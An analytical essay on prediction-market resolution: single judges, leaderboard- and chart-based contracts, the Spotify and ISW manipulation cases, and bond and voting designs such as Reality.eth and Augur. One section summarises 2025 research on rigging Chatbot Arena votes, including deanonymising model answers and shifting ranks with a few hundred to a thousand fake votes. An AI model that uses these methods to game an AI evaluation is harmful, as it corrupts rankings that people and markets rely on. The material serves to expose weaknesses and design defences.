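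In February 2026 traders on Kalshi and Polymarket disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the words without a microphone. Kalshi's market on who would perform had attracted more than $47.3 million in trading, and Polymarket's more than $10 million. Polymarket's contract resolved Yes because she had been there in person, according to the law firm Steptoe. Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", but the company considered it unclear whether she had sung. It froze trading and used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities the rules don't address.

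Kalshi paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. If both platforms had ruled Yes or both had ruled No, a trader holding Yes on one and No on the other would have received $1. Instead, Yes on Polymarket plus No on Kalshi paid $1.74, while the opposite pair paid 26 cents. The two contracts were different bets because they had different definitions and different judges.

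Paying the last traded price is also circular, because Kalshi based its ruling on traders' forecasts of that ruling. If traders come to expect this in doubtful cases, someone with a large position will have a reason to push the price in their favor just before trading stops.

One trader who had bought Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator that oversees Kalshi, and asked for about $3,700 in damages. The commission distanced itself from the dispute, saying it doesn't write or dictate the platforms' rulebooks. Traders can still sue or go to arbitration, but the cost may not be worth it for a loss of that size. Steptoe advises operators to require individual arbitration and to have users waive class actions, which would give each trader an outside judge but make it harder for traders to share the expense.

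Kalshi had already held firmly to a ruling in a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The market's criteria relied on viewing figures from a major news source. *The New York Times* published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Alexander reports that Kalshi paid according to the first. The decision followed the wording but disappointed traders who had predicted the audience correctly. Kalshi would have prevented the argument by specifying whether revisions counted.

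### Contracts about a leader's removal

The most serious drafting problems arise when a contract could pay out on someone's death. In January 2026 traders had bet about $6 million on whether Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, would be out of power by the end of the month. The criteria Alexander quotes covered resignation, detention, any other loss of his position, and being unable to carry out his duties. Alexander joked that the wording was so broad that half an hour in a stuck elevator might qualify.

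Those criteria don't mention death. Dying in office would ordinarily count as losing the position, so someone who bought Yes could reasonably expect a dollar. But paying that dollar would also reward anyone who bet on an assassination or helped to arrange one. Metaculus bars questions about when an individual will die and suggests asking when the person will no longer hold office. That wording is more tasteful, but a death would still settle the question. An exchange that refuses to pay on a death needs to put the exception where traders will see it and say what they'll receive instead. If it announces the exception only after the death, the judge will appear to have changed the contract.

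### What US law requires of an exchange

Kalshi operates under the Commodity Exchange Act, which allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can certify that its own new contract complies and open trading without prior CFTC approval. The CFTC can prohibit contracts involving war or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The Act also requires exchanges to minimize conflicts of interest in their decisions, and CFTC rules require them to bar employees from trading the contracts they list.

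Kalshi's staff are therefore subject to a trading ban, while a Manifold author may bet on a question and then rule on it. But these requirements leave the exchange to decide what "perform" means. They also can't make a contract safe when one person controls the outcome. At the end of a Coinbase earnings call, chief executive Brian Armstrong read out a list of words that traders had bet on him saying, and a judge would have been right to rule that he had said them. The market was worth about $50,000, and Armstrong later described his comments as trolling.

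Contracts on AI releases have a similar weakness, because a company's employees may know the launch date or be able to change it. Prosecutors could treat some of this conduct as fraud. Steptoe cites Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, who expects more prosecutions involving prediction markets.

### Why platforms still use one judge

Alexander roughly estimates that Kalshi resolves close to 5,000 markets a month and Polymarket about 1,000. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per ruling. At that rate, 5,000 rulings would take about 1,080 hours, or the full-time work of seven people. Many of Kalshi's markets are on sports and must take far less time, but sending every market to a panel of three would still triple the work, and most of the extra rulings would only confirm a score that anyone could look up.

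Alexander argues that a few lurid disputes prove little unless we know how many markets resolve properly, and he thinks platforms have handled most disputed cases about as well as possible. He is probably right that most rulings are sound. But the number of bad rulings can understate the harm, because traders fight hardest over large markets, and correct rulings on small contracts don't compensate people who lost money on a large one such as the Super Bowl.

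A single judge can also be more consistent than a changing group of voters, if the same person or team handles similar questions. Metaculus' staff can apply one policy on outdated sources across the whole site. On Manifold, two authors can ask nearly the same question about a model release and disagree about whether a limited preview counts. A known judge is also easier to hold accountable. Readers knew whom to blame for the first ruling on Alexander's bet, and he withdrew the ruling within weeks. A Kalshi trader can blame the company, but may never learn which employee made the decision or why.

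### Limiting what the judge can gain

Banning authors from trading on their own questions is easy and removes the most obvious temptation. It would have stopped Quinesweeper from buying Yes, but not from telling friends to buy it. The ban would have to start when the question opens, because an author who can trade until the deadline can profit from every clarification made before then. A ban wouldn't have helped much with Alexander's image bet, where the larger stake was his reputation.

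When the judge's reputation is at stake, someone else needs to rule. Alexander and Vitor had named Gwern as a judge from the start, but their terms called on him only if they disagreed, and Alexander announced his first win without asking Vitor. It would have worked better to send the decision to Gwern automatically and let no one claim victory until he had seen the images. Alexander used a more distant judge for a $250,000 bet on the origins of COVID. He explains in *Open Thread 446* that the bet depended on whether new evidence would shift polls of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. He kept the terms secret until the result to avoid influencing the forecasters.

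Published reasons let outsiders check a ruling, particularly if the judge gives them before making it final. A Manifold user who wrote a question on whether Yann LeCun would remain Meta's chief AI scientist admitted that the criteria had proved ambiguous. Meta had brought in Alexandr Wang above LeCun, who technically kept his title within the company's research laboratory. The user set out the considerations and invited more evidence before deciding. Traders could then challenge a specific step in the reasoning, which is harder when a platform announces only the answer.

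An appeal is most useful if it goes to someone who didn't make the original ruling and has no position in the market. Manifold's moderators meet the first condition, but they defer to authors on close calls. Metaculus will reconsider its close calls, but with the same staff. For real-money contracts, the appeal should also come before the payout, since an exchange may struggle to recover money that winners have withdrawn. After the Super Bowl, Kalshi had frozen trading and still held everyone's money, so it could have published its proposed reading of "singing" and let an outside arbitrator review it before paying anyone.

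## Leaderboards and charts as the judge

A contract can pay according to a number that somebody else publishes, which leaves its resolver almost nothing to interpret. Polymarket's "best AI model" markets work this way. The one described in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays people who backed the company whose model is first on the Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. The resolver only has to check which model is first. This avoids most arguments about what "best" means, but it also lets anyone who can change which model is first change who gets paid.

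### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena turns these votes into scores on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players. If one model's score is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is:

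share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of those votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4%. When the top models are that close, few individual users would notice the preference that decides first place, yet the market pays in full the people who bet on the leader and pays everyone else nothing.

Voters also respond to presentation, and may prefer a long answer with headings and bullet points to a plain one that is just as good. Arena's style-control option estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and adjusts the scores accordingly. The same votes therefore produce two rankings, which can have different leaders on the same day because a model that owes part of its success to formatting will do worse with the option on.

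Polymarket has run markets on both rankings, with style control on and with it off. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* shows a 2025 market that used the ranking with style control off and attracted $4.7 million in trading. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows one that used the ranking with style control on and attracted $2.4 million. Google won both. A market's title doesn't reliably show which ranking it uses. "Top" meant style control on in December, but Polymarket Explorer's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* shows that it had meant style control off that summer. The December rules also describe "on" as the leaderboard's default setting, so a trader in the October market who simply opened the page could have been looking at the wrong ranking.

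### Ties, clocks and missing pages

The 2025 markets broke ties on score alphabetically by company name, so Google would have beaten xAI. Polymarket later made such ties much less likely. Its rules for the end of 2026 order models by rank, then by score, including any unrounded values in the leaderboard's data, and use alphabetical order only if the models are still tied. When the options are individual models, alphabetical order is based on the full model name. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*, "claude-opus-4-6" would beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" because its name is shorter.

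Other contracts treat ties differently. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for its own Arena contract, ranks models by "Rank (UB)" (upper bound), then breaks ties by score, number of votes, and earlier release date, in that order. A model's Rank (UB) depends on how many others are clearly better after accounting for uncertainty in the votes, so several models can share first place. Under Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie on Rank (UB) would resolve every option to No, so a trader could have picked the model with the highest score and still lost because the runner-up was too close. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* shows a market in which a tie for the top score was enough for Yes.

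Kalshi's terms specify checking the Arena leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern, two hours before Polymarket does, so a model added at 11 could win on Polymarket and lose on Kalshi. In Polymarket's June market, a model that wasn't on the list when the market opened would count as "Other", even if everyone recognized it as the new leader.

If the leaderboard is offline at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first check after it comes back online. If the leaderboard has shut down permanently, the end-of-2026 market switches to another source, which the rules don't name. Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* shows that an August 2026 market would instead have resolved to "Other". That rule is clearer, but annulling the market would have been fairer, because under the rule a website's closure would have been enough to pay people who had bet on an unlisted company.

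### Can someone rig the leaderboard?

Two teams tested in 2025 whether dishonest voters could change Arena's ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations using about 1.7 million historical votes. Voting dishonestly only when the favored model appeared was inefficient, because Arena had more than 190 models and each took part in only about 1% of new contests. But Elo scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also change the favored model's score. An attacker who used all the contests could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of added votes.

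In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked an offline copy of the Arena leaderboard without its protections. They could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, so hiding the names offered little protection. About a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. After working with the researchers, its developers began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots.

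Huang and colleagues concluded that the defenses make an attack substantially more expensive. The group includes Arena's founders, who have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though they also published the weakness. Neither study measured the cost of rigging the live site today. Getting a thousand votes counted may cost much more on a site that discards most of an attacker's votes than on an unprotected copy.

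There is no documented case of anyone rigging Arena to win a bet, but small movements near the top would be hard to recognize as fraud because new models and honest votes constantly move the scores.

Arena's staff could affect a result much more easily than a voter could, because they decide when to add a model and which votes to discard as suspicious. The rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* bar employees of the source and anyone with important inside information from trading. Like a trading ban on question authors, this doesn't stop insiders from tipping off friends.

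### A song that reached number one for a day

In June 2026 Kalshi had a market on which artists would have a number-one song on Spotify's daily US chart that month. Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" had spent weeks in the top five without reaching first place, and Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* reported that traders had put his chances below 3%. Then the song's streams jumped by about 70% in a day, and it topped the chart for 29 June.

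Caleb Davies, a trader who follows Spotify's data closely, had already warned Kalshi that someone seemed to be inflating streams. In *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026), he describes noticing strange increases for songs by Olivia Dean and Drake. Of roughly 200 songs on two consecutive daily charts, 195 had lost streams, as usual for a Sunday. Those two had gained streams, and all the excess came from the United States. He asked Kalshi not to pay until it had investigated.

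Todd won the next day, and Davies wrote again. Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, replied that only Spotify could verify the numbers and that there were "some plausible reasons" they might be real. According to Davies, Kalshi paid out minutes later. The following day Spotify removed 523,000 streams from the song's total. Without them, the song would have placed fourth.

Davies lost $4,500, so he isn't a neutral witness, but news reports support the main sequence of events. *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reported about $3 million in trading on the market and confirmed that Kalshi had paid out before the correction. Who bought the streams remains unproven. *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) found no definitive evidence that Kalshi traders were responsible, and nobody has suggested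 that Todd was involved. Davies says that open interest in the Todd option rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the jump, while other unlikely options saw no increase. DeNault told him that Kalshi saw no trader benefiting suspiciously. Kalshi can identify who bought the Todd option, so it can settle that question much more easily than Davies can, but it hasn't published its findings.

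Kalshi's *STREAMRANK*, its terms for contracts on chart positions, excludes revisions made after a contract expires. Kalshi similarly paid on the first viewing figure for the Oscars. *STREAMRANK* also lets Kalshi review an outcome before paying, so if it governed this market, Kalshi could have waited under its own rules. A delay wouldn't have been unusual, since Davies recalls that another payout in the same market took more than a week.

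Waiting might not have changed the answer. Gil reported that Spotify's updated charts moved "Earrings" to fourth, but Davies says that Spotify never revises its daily charts and that the song is still first on the 29 June chart. If Davies is right, a contract that relied strictly on that chart would have paid Yes however long Kalshi waited. To prevent that, the rules would have needed to say that fake streams don't count.

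### A war map with an unauthorized edit

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to resolve a market on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, and that the advance disappeared from the map after the market resolved.

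According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some winners made profits of up to 33,000%. A 33,000% profit means buying a contract for about 0.3 cents that pays one dollar. The false edit showed Russia in control of a key intersection in the town, where Ukrainian troops were still fighting.

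The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) apologized for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), but didn't identify the editor or mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, whereas 404 Media put the supposed capture before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, which was early morning in Washington. Responsible Statecraft found that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and a source said the person had been fired. This makes it likely that someone at ISW made the edit, but it doesn't establish that the researcher placed a bet or took money from someone who had.

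Bot detection doesn't help against a person with permission to edit the map, but a second source might have. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* notes that several Polymarket contracts also named DeepStateMap.Live, another map of the war, but only as a backup. ISW's map was online, so the backup was never used. Requiring both maps to show a capture would have forced a manipulator to corrupt two organizations. It would also have delayed some correct rulings, because the maps' editors often have good reasons to disagree about where the front line is.

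ISW now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final, so a contract could count only the final version. But ISW made this change for its readers, and told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps to settle bets. Spotify also asked Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo. A publisher that never agreed to be a resolution source has no duty to time its corrections to suit a market's payouts.

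### When manipulation pays

Suppose a trader holds contracts that will pay W dollars if they win. Let q be the chance of winning without interference, r the chance with it, and C the cost of interfering, including the expected cost of getting caught. The contracts are worth qW on average if the trader does nothing and rW − C if the trader interferes. What the trader paid for them is the same either way, so it drops out, and manipulation is profitable on average when:

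(r − q) × W > C

Castle, a company that sells bot detection, gives the example of a campaign that raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%. If the contracts pay $100,000, that increase is worth $50,000 on average, so a campaign that costs less is profitable on average even though it will fail 30% of the time.

A manipulator who doesn't yet own the contracts has to buy them, and large purchases raise the price. If the average price is m, the expected profit is (r − m) × W − C. At 20 cents a contract, the manipulator in Castle's example still gains $50,000 before costs. If buying 100,000 contracts pushes the average price to 35 cents, the gain falls to $35,000. A market with little trading gives some protection because the manipulator can't find enough people to bet against.

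Unlikely outcomes also attract manipulators because they lose much less if the plan fails. Raising a chance from 3% to 53% is also worth $50,000 on a $100,000 payout, but the contracts cost about $3,000 instead of $20,000. The Todd and Myrnohrad contracts were both cheap long shots. The losers on the other side can include people who thought they were taking almost no risk. Davies says he regularly bet a couple of hundred thousand dollars that unlikely artists would not reach number one, to earn a couple of thousand in a few days. Similar bets may explain why Microsoft, which had no realistic chance, was the most heavily traded option in Polymarket's October 2025 market.

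The Spotify figures allow a rough version of the test. Suppose one trader owned all $70,000 of the open interest that Davies reported, measured by what it would pay, and fake streams raised the chance of winning from 3% to nearly 100%. The trader's position would gain about $68,000 in value, or 13 cents for each of the 523,000 streams that Spotify removed. People who fake streams for royalties make money only if each stream costs them less than the royalty it earns, which is usually well under a cent. At that cost, the manipulation would have been very profitable. The estimate is on the high side because some of the buyers were probably innocent, and it leaves out the risk of prison for faking streams.

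For Arena, nobody outside the company can estimate C with much confidence. The possible gains vary widely. The October 2025 market attracted $4.7 million in trading, while Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows only $67,000 for a one-day market in 2026. A market that small probably wouldn't pay for a serious campaign by itself, but Castle points out that an attacker could reuse the same accounts for one bet after another, which would spread the cost.

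InGame quotes a March 2026 advisory in which CFTC staff said they expected a US exchange to assess the "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance" of its sources before listing a contract. Traders may not get to read the assessment. The appendices on the source and on compliance are confidential in Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), a filing for a contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best Arena scores.

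### Averages, delays and caps

Averaging over time reduces the effect of a brief distortion. Kalshi's *CRYPTO* contracts already use the average price over 60 seconds instead of a single trade. On Spotify, 523,000 fake streams in one day would add only about 17,000 a day to a 30-day average. A contract on the month's most-streamed song would therefore be much harder to manipulate than one that pays if a song is first on any day. The daily version also lets a manipulator choose the easiest day.

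Averaging daily results would protect Arena's leaderboard less than it would a streaming chart. Fake streams affect one day's chart, but a fake vote keeps influencing Arena's scores until someone removes it, so an attacker who voted before the averaging period began could distort every day of it. Averaging would still give Arena longer to find the fake votes, but forecasters would then be predicting the leader over a period instead of on a single date. A model released on 28 December might lead at the end of the year and have almost no effect on December's average.

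Delaying the payout deals with the problem more directly, by leaving time for a snapshot to be corrected. A day's wait would have revealed the problem in both the Spotify and Myrnohrad cases. Waiting locks up traders' money, so a long delay would make most sense for large markets and surprising results. Kalshi could, for example, pay routine winners the next day but hold the money for a week when an outcome given a 3% chance wins or someone submits credible evidence of fraud.

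A delay works only if the rules specify which value counts. If the resolver checks the live leaderboard a week later, the manipulator can target that date instead, and honest changes during the week can alter the result. A better rule is to use the value for the original date, including any corrections the publisher makes before the payout. Arena would have to agree to recalculate the noon ranking without the votes it had since rejected, and its staff would then have the final say on who got paid.

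Caps limit W, the amount a manipulator can win. Manipulation is unprofitable when W is below C / (r − q), the cost of the campaign divided by the increase in the chance of winning. If a campaign costs $20,000 and raises that chance by 50 percentage points, no manipulator should be able to collect more than $40,000. C is hard to estimate, especially when the publisher keeps its defenses secret.

Kalshi's terms for both chart and Arena contracts set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per option for each member. In futures markets, that normally means a level at which the exchange can question a trader or order a reduction, which is weaker than a fixed limit. If the $25,000 refers to the amount staked, a member could bet it on a long shot at three cents a contract and win a payout of more than $800,000. A useful cap has to limit the payout and apply to the combined positions of traders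 acting together.

Even then, each exchange can monitor only its own traders. Someone who rigged Arena's ranking could collect on both Polymarket and Kalshi, and on the weekly and monthly contracts that depended on the same noon check. A developer might also gain more from the publicity of first place than from any of these markets, and a cap on bets doesn't reduce that incentive.

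## Dispute bonds: making a false answer unprofitable

Besides capping positions to limit what a manipulator can win, a platform can require dispute bonds, which increase what the manipulator can lose. Anyone may answer a question by posting money behind the answer, and anyone who disagrees may overturn it by posting more. When the dispute ends, those who backed the final answer get their money back and take most or all of what the other side posted. A stranger can therefore earn money by checking the facts and correcting a mistake, and the platform doesn't have to employ a judge for every question.

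There still has to be a way to end a dispute, or the richer side could keep posting bonds. Reality.eth and Augur, both built on the Ethereum blockchain, end disputes in different ways.

### Reality.eth and the doubling bond

Suppose someone asks Reality.eth whether an AI model scored at least 80% on a programming test, and the first person to answer posts $10 on Yes. Changing the answer to No takes at least $20, and changing it back to Yes takes at least $40. Each new answer restarts a countdown. If the countdown runs out, the latest answer stands.

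Doubling keeps arguments short. After ten reversals the bond is $10,240, and after twenty it is more than $10 million. But the rule sets only a minimum, so a rich liar can jump from $40 to $50,000. The next honest person must then find $100,000 before the countdown ends, even if the right answer takes a minute to look up.

To protect against this, the person asking the question names an arbitrator in advance. Anyone can pay a fee to have the arbitrator rule, so the honest side has to raise the fee instead of $100,000, but nobody will pay it if it is more than the question is worth. Liu and colleagues classify Reality.eth as a system in which the public supplies the answers and a trusted operator checks them. The bonds reduce how often the arbitrator has to rule, but when it does, the result depends on the arbitrator's honesty.

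### Augur's rounds of staking

Augur tries to do without an arbitrator by having holders of its token, REP (short for Reputation), judge outcomes. According to *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019), the white paper for the system's second version, the person who creates a market names a reporter, who has 24 hours after the event to give an answer. If the reporter misses the deadline, anyone may answer, and the first person to do so receives a bond that the creator put up, provided the answer survives any dispute.

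Token holders can then dispute the answer by staking REP on a different one, and they can pool their tokens to do it. The stake they need is:

bond = 2A − 3B

Here A is all the stake on the market so far, and B is the stake already on the challenger's answer. If the first reporter has 100 on Yes, the argument runs like this:

| Step | Bond | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer: Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
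| Challenge: No | 2 × 100 − 3 × 0 = 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Counter: Yes | 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Next challenge: No | 2 × 600 − 3 × 200 = 600 | 400 | 800 |

After every successful challenge, the leading answer has twice as much stake as all the others combined. If A is the total stake before the challenge and B is the part already on the challenger's answer, the bond raises B to 2A − 2B, which is twice the A − B staked on other answers. If the leading answer survives, the losers therefore forfeit half as much as the winners staked. Augur destroys a fifth of the forfeited tokens and gives the rest to the winners, for a return of 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For example, if nobody answers the Yes side's counter of 300, the No side loses 200, Augur destroys 40, and the Yes side shares 160 on a stake of 400.

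A February 2018 version of *Augur* (2015) gave the return as 50%, which is what the formula gives if Augur destroys none of the stake. Destroying some of it lowers the return, but it also means that someone who supplies all the stake on both sides can't prolong a dispute and still get every token back.

Augur's dispute bonds soon double from one round to the next. *What is a fork?*, a community guide, gives an example that starts with 0.35 REP on the first answer, followed by bonds of 0.7, 1.05, 2.1 and so on. The twentieth bond exceeds 275,000 REP, or 2.5% of all the tokens, and at that point Augur stops taking bonds and splits.

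### Splitting the whole system

The split, called a fork, creates a separate copy of Augur for each possible answer, including Invalid, which is Augur's form of annulment. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of these copies, or "universes". They can't move them back, and any tokens they leave behind stay locked in the old system. The market resolves to the answer whose universe receives the most tokens.

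A holder could still vote for a false answer, but Peterson and colleagues expect traders to abandon any universe that adopts one. Its tokens would then earn no fees and be worth nothing, even if it had attracted the majority. An attacker who won the ruling would therefore lose the value of every token used to win it.

The attack is unprofitable only if that loss exceeds what the attacker could take. In the worst case, someone who wins a fork captures all the funds in Augur's unsettled markets, known as its open interest. Other contracts may copy Augur's rulings without paying it fees, and nobody can measure how much money they hold. Peterson and colleagues allow for an extra half of the open interest to cover these contracts, which makes the possible gain 1.5 times the open interest. If half of all REP goes to the truthful universe, the attacker has to sacrifice the other half. That half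 must be worth more than 1.5 times the open interest, so all REP together must be worth more than three times the open interest. Augur aims for five times to leave a margin, and it raises traders' fees when the token's value falls short.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that half the tokens will go to the truth. If only 20% did, an attacker would need only slightly more than 20%, and the tokens would have to be worth 7.5 times the open interest. There were good reasons to doubt the turnout. Omelchenko reported in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* in October 2025 that Augur's old interface no longer loaded properly. REP had also lost more than 99% of its value since a peak above $340. With about 11 million tokens at roughly $3.50 or less each, all REP was worth less than $40 million. By the three-times rule, that could secure about $13 million of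 open interest, which a few popular markets could exceed.

Micah Zoltu, one of the white paper's authors, had by then collected 200,000 REP to force Augur's first fork. He planned to imitate an attack, lose the tokens and find out which holders were paying attention. Nobody had tried it before because, as Zoltu pointed out, the design makes it unprofitable. By mid-2026 the fork was under way, over a market on NASA's Artemis II moon mission. A promotional article in The Defiant, *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, presented the fork as a test under "real economic conditions".

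The conditions were easier than that suggests, because Zoltu chose a time when Augur had no active markets and nobody could make much money from a false ruling. The fork can therefore test whether holders turn up, but not whether they would refuse a large bribe.

Augur's developers have also proposed a successor that would create new tokens after a fork and auction them, forcing an attacker to buy control twice. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, the successor's white paper estimates that an attack would cost about 134% of the value of all the tokens, compared with about 92% for the older design. Both figures come from the designers and still depend on the price of a token that has already collapsed once.

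### Deep pockets, small questions and long waits

Before a fork, an attacker can win by posting a bond that nobody matches in time. Augur reduces this risk by letting people pool their stake. Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all REP, Augur also makes both sides wait for the next weekly window, which gives the honest side longer to raise money. Peterson and colleagues think the 40% return, backed by the threat of a fork, guarantees that someone will dispute every false answer.

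That is hard to believe for small markets. If a false answer has 0.35 REP behind it, a challenger stakes 0.7 REP and earns 0.28 REP, which was worth less than a dollar at the 2025 price. A question about an AI system's test score might have few traders and require reading a long technical report, so a false answer could survive because the reward for correcting it was too small. A larger first bond would attract more challengers, but it would also discourage honest people from answering.

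Delaying a payout is cheap at first. Suppose the true answer starts with 0.35 REP and an attacker challenges it five times, each time waiting until the round is about to end. The attacker's five bonds total about 179 REP, or roughly $600 at the 2025 price. After the first day, each round can last a week, so this could delay the payout for about five weeks. The honest side would eventually earn its 40%, but traders outside the dispute would not be compensated for waiting. Some might sell winning contracts at a discount, perhaps to the attacker.

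A serious dispute takes much longer. Zoltu expected one to last 12 to 20 weeks, followed by the two-month fork. During a fork, no other unsettled market can settle, even if nobody doubts its answer.

Bonds also give little protection when a dishonest person controls the resolution source. Peterson and colleagues imagine a market creator who names her own website as the source. She reports A, then changes the site to show B. Honest holders see the mismatch and stake on B, so she changes the site back to A. Whatever the final answer, some people who correctly reported what the site showed will lose their stake. The only remedy Peterson and colleagues offer is for holders to identify such markets publicly and agree to rule them Invalid. Someone who can edit an AI leaderboard or a war map could do the same on a larger scale.

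### A bribe that may cost nothing

Many voting systems pay voters for matching the majority, on the theory that each voter expects the others to answer truthfully. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to exploit these payments, which he called the "P + epsilon" attack. P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the true answer is No, and each voter earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker sets up a contract that automatically pays $11 to anyone who votes Yes and ends up in the minority. A voter now faces these payments:

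| | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote No | $10 | $0 |
| Vote Yes | $11, from the attacker | $10 |

Each voter earns more by voting Yes, however the others vote. If every voter realizes this and votes Yes, then Yes wins and the attacker owes nothing, because no Yes voter is in the minority. With 100 voters, the attacker has to lock up about $1,100 to make the promise believable, but gets all of it back.

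One defense is to make voters post a deposit that they lose if they end up in the minority. With a $100 deposit, the attacker has to promise and lock up $111 instead of $11. That would stop a poor attacker but not a rich one, because the attacker still pays nothing if the bribe works.

Someone who wants the true answer to win can also make a counteroffer by promising to pay No voters if they end up in the minority. Each voter would then prefer to be on the losing side, so the attacker could no longer count on winning without paying. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic voting scheme may resist the attack somewhat. But a counteroffer requires someone to notice the bribe before the vote closes and have enough at stake to respond.

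The forum post also discusses paying voters in a token that should lose value if people discover that the ruling was corrupt. UMA, the system Polymarket uses, does this. A large holder then has a strong reason to refuse a bribe. But a small holder's vote will rarely change the result, so they face the same fall in the token's price either way and might as well take the bribe.

Augur's fork is a better answer, at least in theory, because the reward no longer depends on matching the majority. Tokens in a false universe are supposed to be worthless even if most holders go there. The attacker would have to compensate voters for the value of their tokens, even if the attack succeeded. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* describes a related benefit of forking, which lets an honest minority leave and cut out the attacker's holdings.

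Bribes matter less if voters already have reasons to lie. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2017), Rupert Freeman, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock studied judges who may hold positions in the market they are judging. Their design uses money from trading fees to pay a judge for agreeing with another judge. As Liu and colleagues note, the design produces a fractional outcome instead of Yes or No. If 40 of 50 judges vote Yes, a Yes contract pays 80 cents.

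Setting the payout to the fraction of judges who vote Yes limits what one judge can gain by lying. With 50 judges, switching one vote moves the payout by two cents, so a judge who holds 1,000 contracts gains $20. An honest vote therefore has to earn at least $20 more in expected rewards than a dishonest one. For a judge with 50,000 contracts, the difference has to be at least $1,000. The design is practical only if judges' positions are small compared with the fees, or if there are many judges. Also, a trader who correctly bought Yes can receive less than a dollar because a few judges were careless.

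### Matching the stake to the prize

Liu and colleagues calculate the necessary stake separately for each disputed market. Let π be the most an attacker could gain from a false ruling, and α the share of the votes needed to control it. If voters have put W at risk, an attacker must risk at least αW. The attack can't be profitable if αW is at least π, which means:

W ≥ π / α

If a false ruling is worth $2 million and half the votes can decide it, at least $4 million must be at risk. Augur's three-times rule is the same calculation, with π equal to 1.5 times the open interest and α equal to one half. But Augur tries to keep its token's price high enough by adjusting fees weekly, whereas the protocol that Liu and colleagues propose blocks a market from going to a vote until enough stake is behind it.

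The simple test fails if voters use the same stake to back several markets. If the same $4 million backs two markets, each worth $2 million to an attacker, each market passes the test separately. But an attacker with half the stake could corrupt both, gain $4 million and lose only $2 million, because the protocol can confiscate the tokens only once.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues divide each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to their votes, then add up each voter's share across all the markets. If the total is more than the voter has, some of the markets must wait. In their example, a voter has a stake of 1 and two markets each require 3/5. The voter can support either market, but supporting both would require 6/5, so the protocol can't admit both on that voter's stake alone. Together, the two $2 million markets would need $8 million.

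A stake deters lying only if someone can confiscate it. If a vote can't be reviewed, the system treats the winning answer as true, so voters who win with a false answer aren't directly penalized. Liu and colleagues add a second tier of review. If someone challenges a proposed answer, token holders vote and the market pays out immediately, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can then post a bond and appeal to a trusted authority. The authority can confiscate the stake of voters who backed a false answer and use it to compensate the people they harmed, but it doesn't reverse the payout.

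This lets honest winners use their money without waiting for the appeal, and the trusted authority has to examine only the rulings that someone appeals. The proof that manipulation is unprofitable assumes that someone will appeal every manipulated ruling in time and that the authority will always punish the right voters. The design therefore still needs a trustworthy authority, because a corrupt one could let liars keep their stake or confiscate the stake of honest voters.

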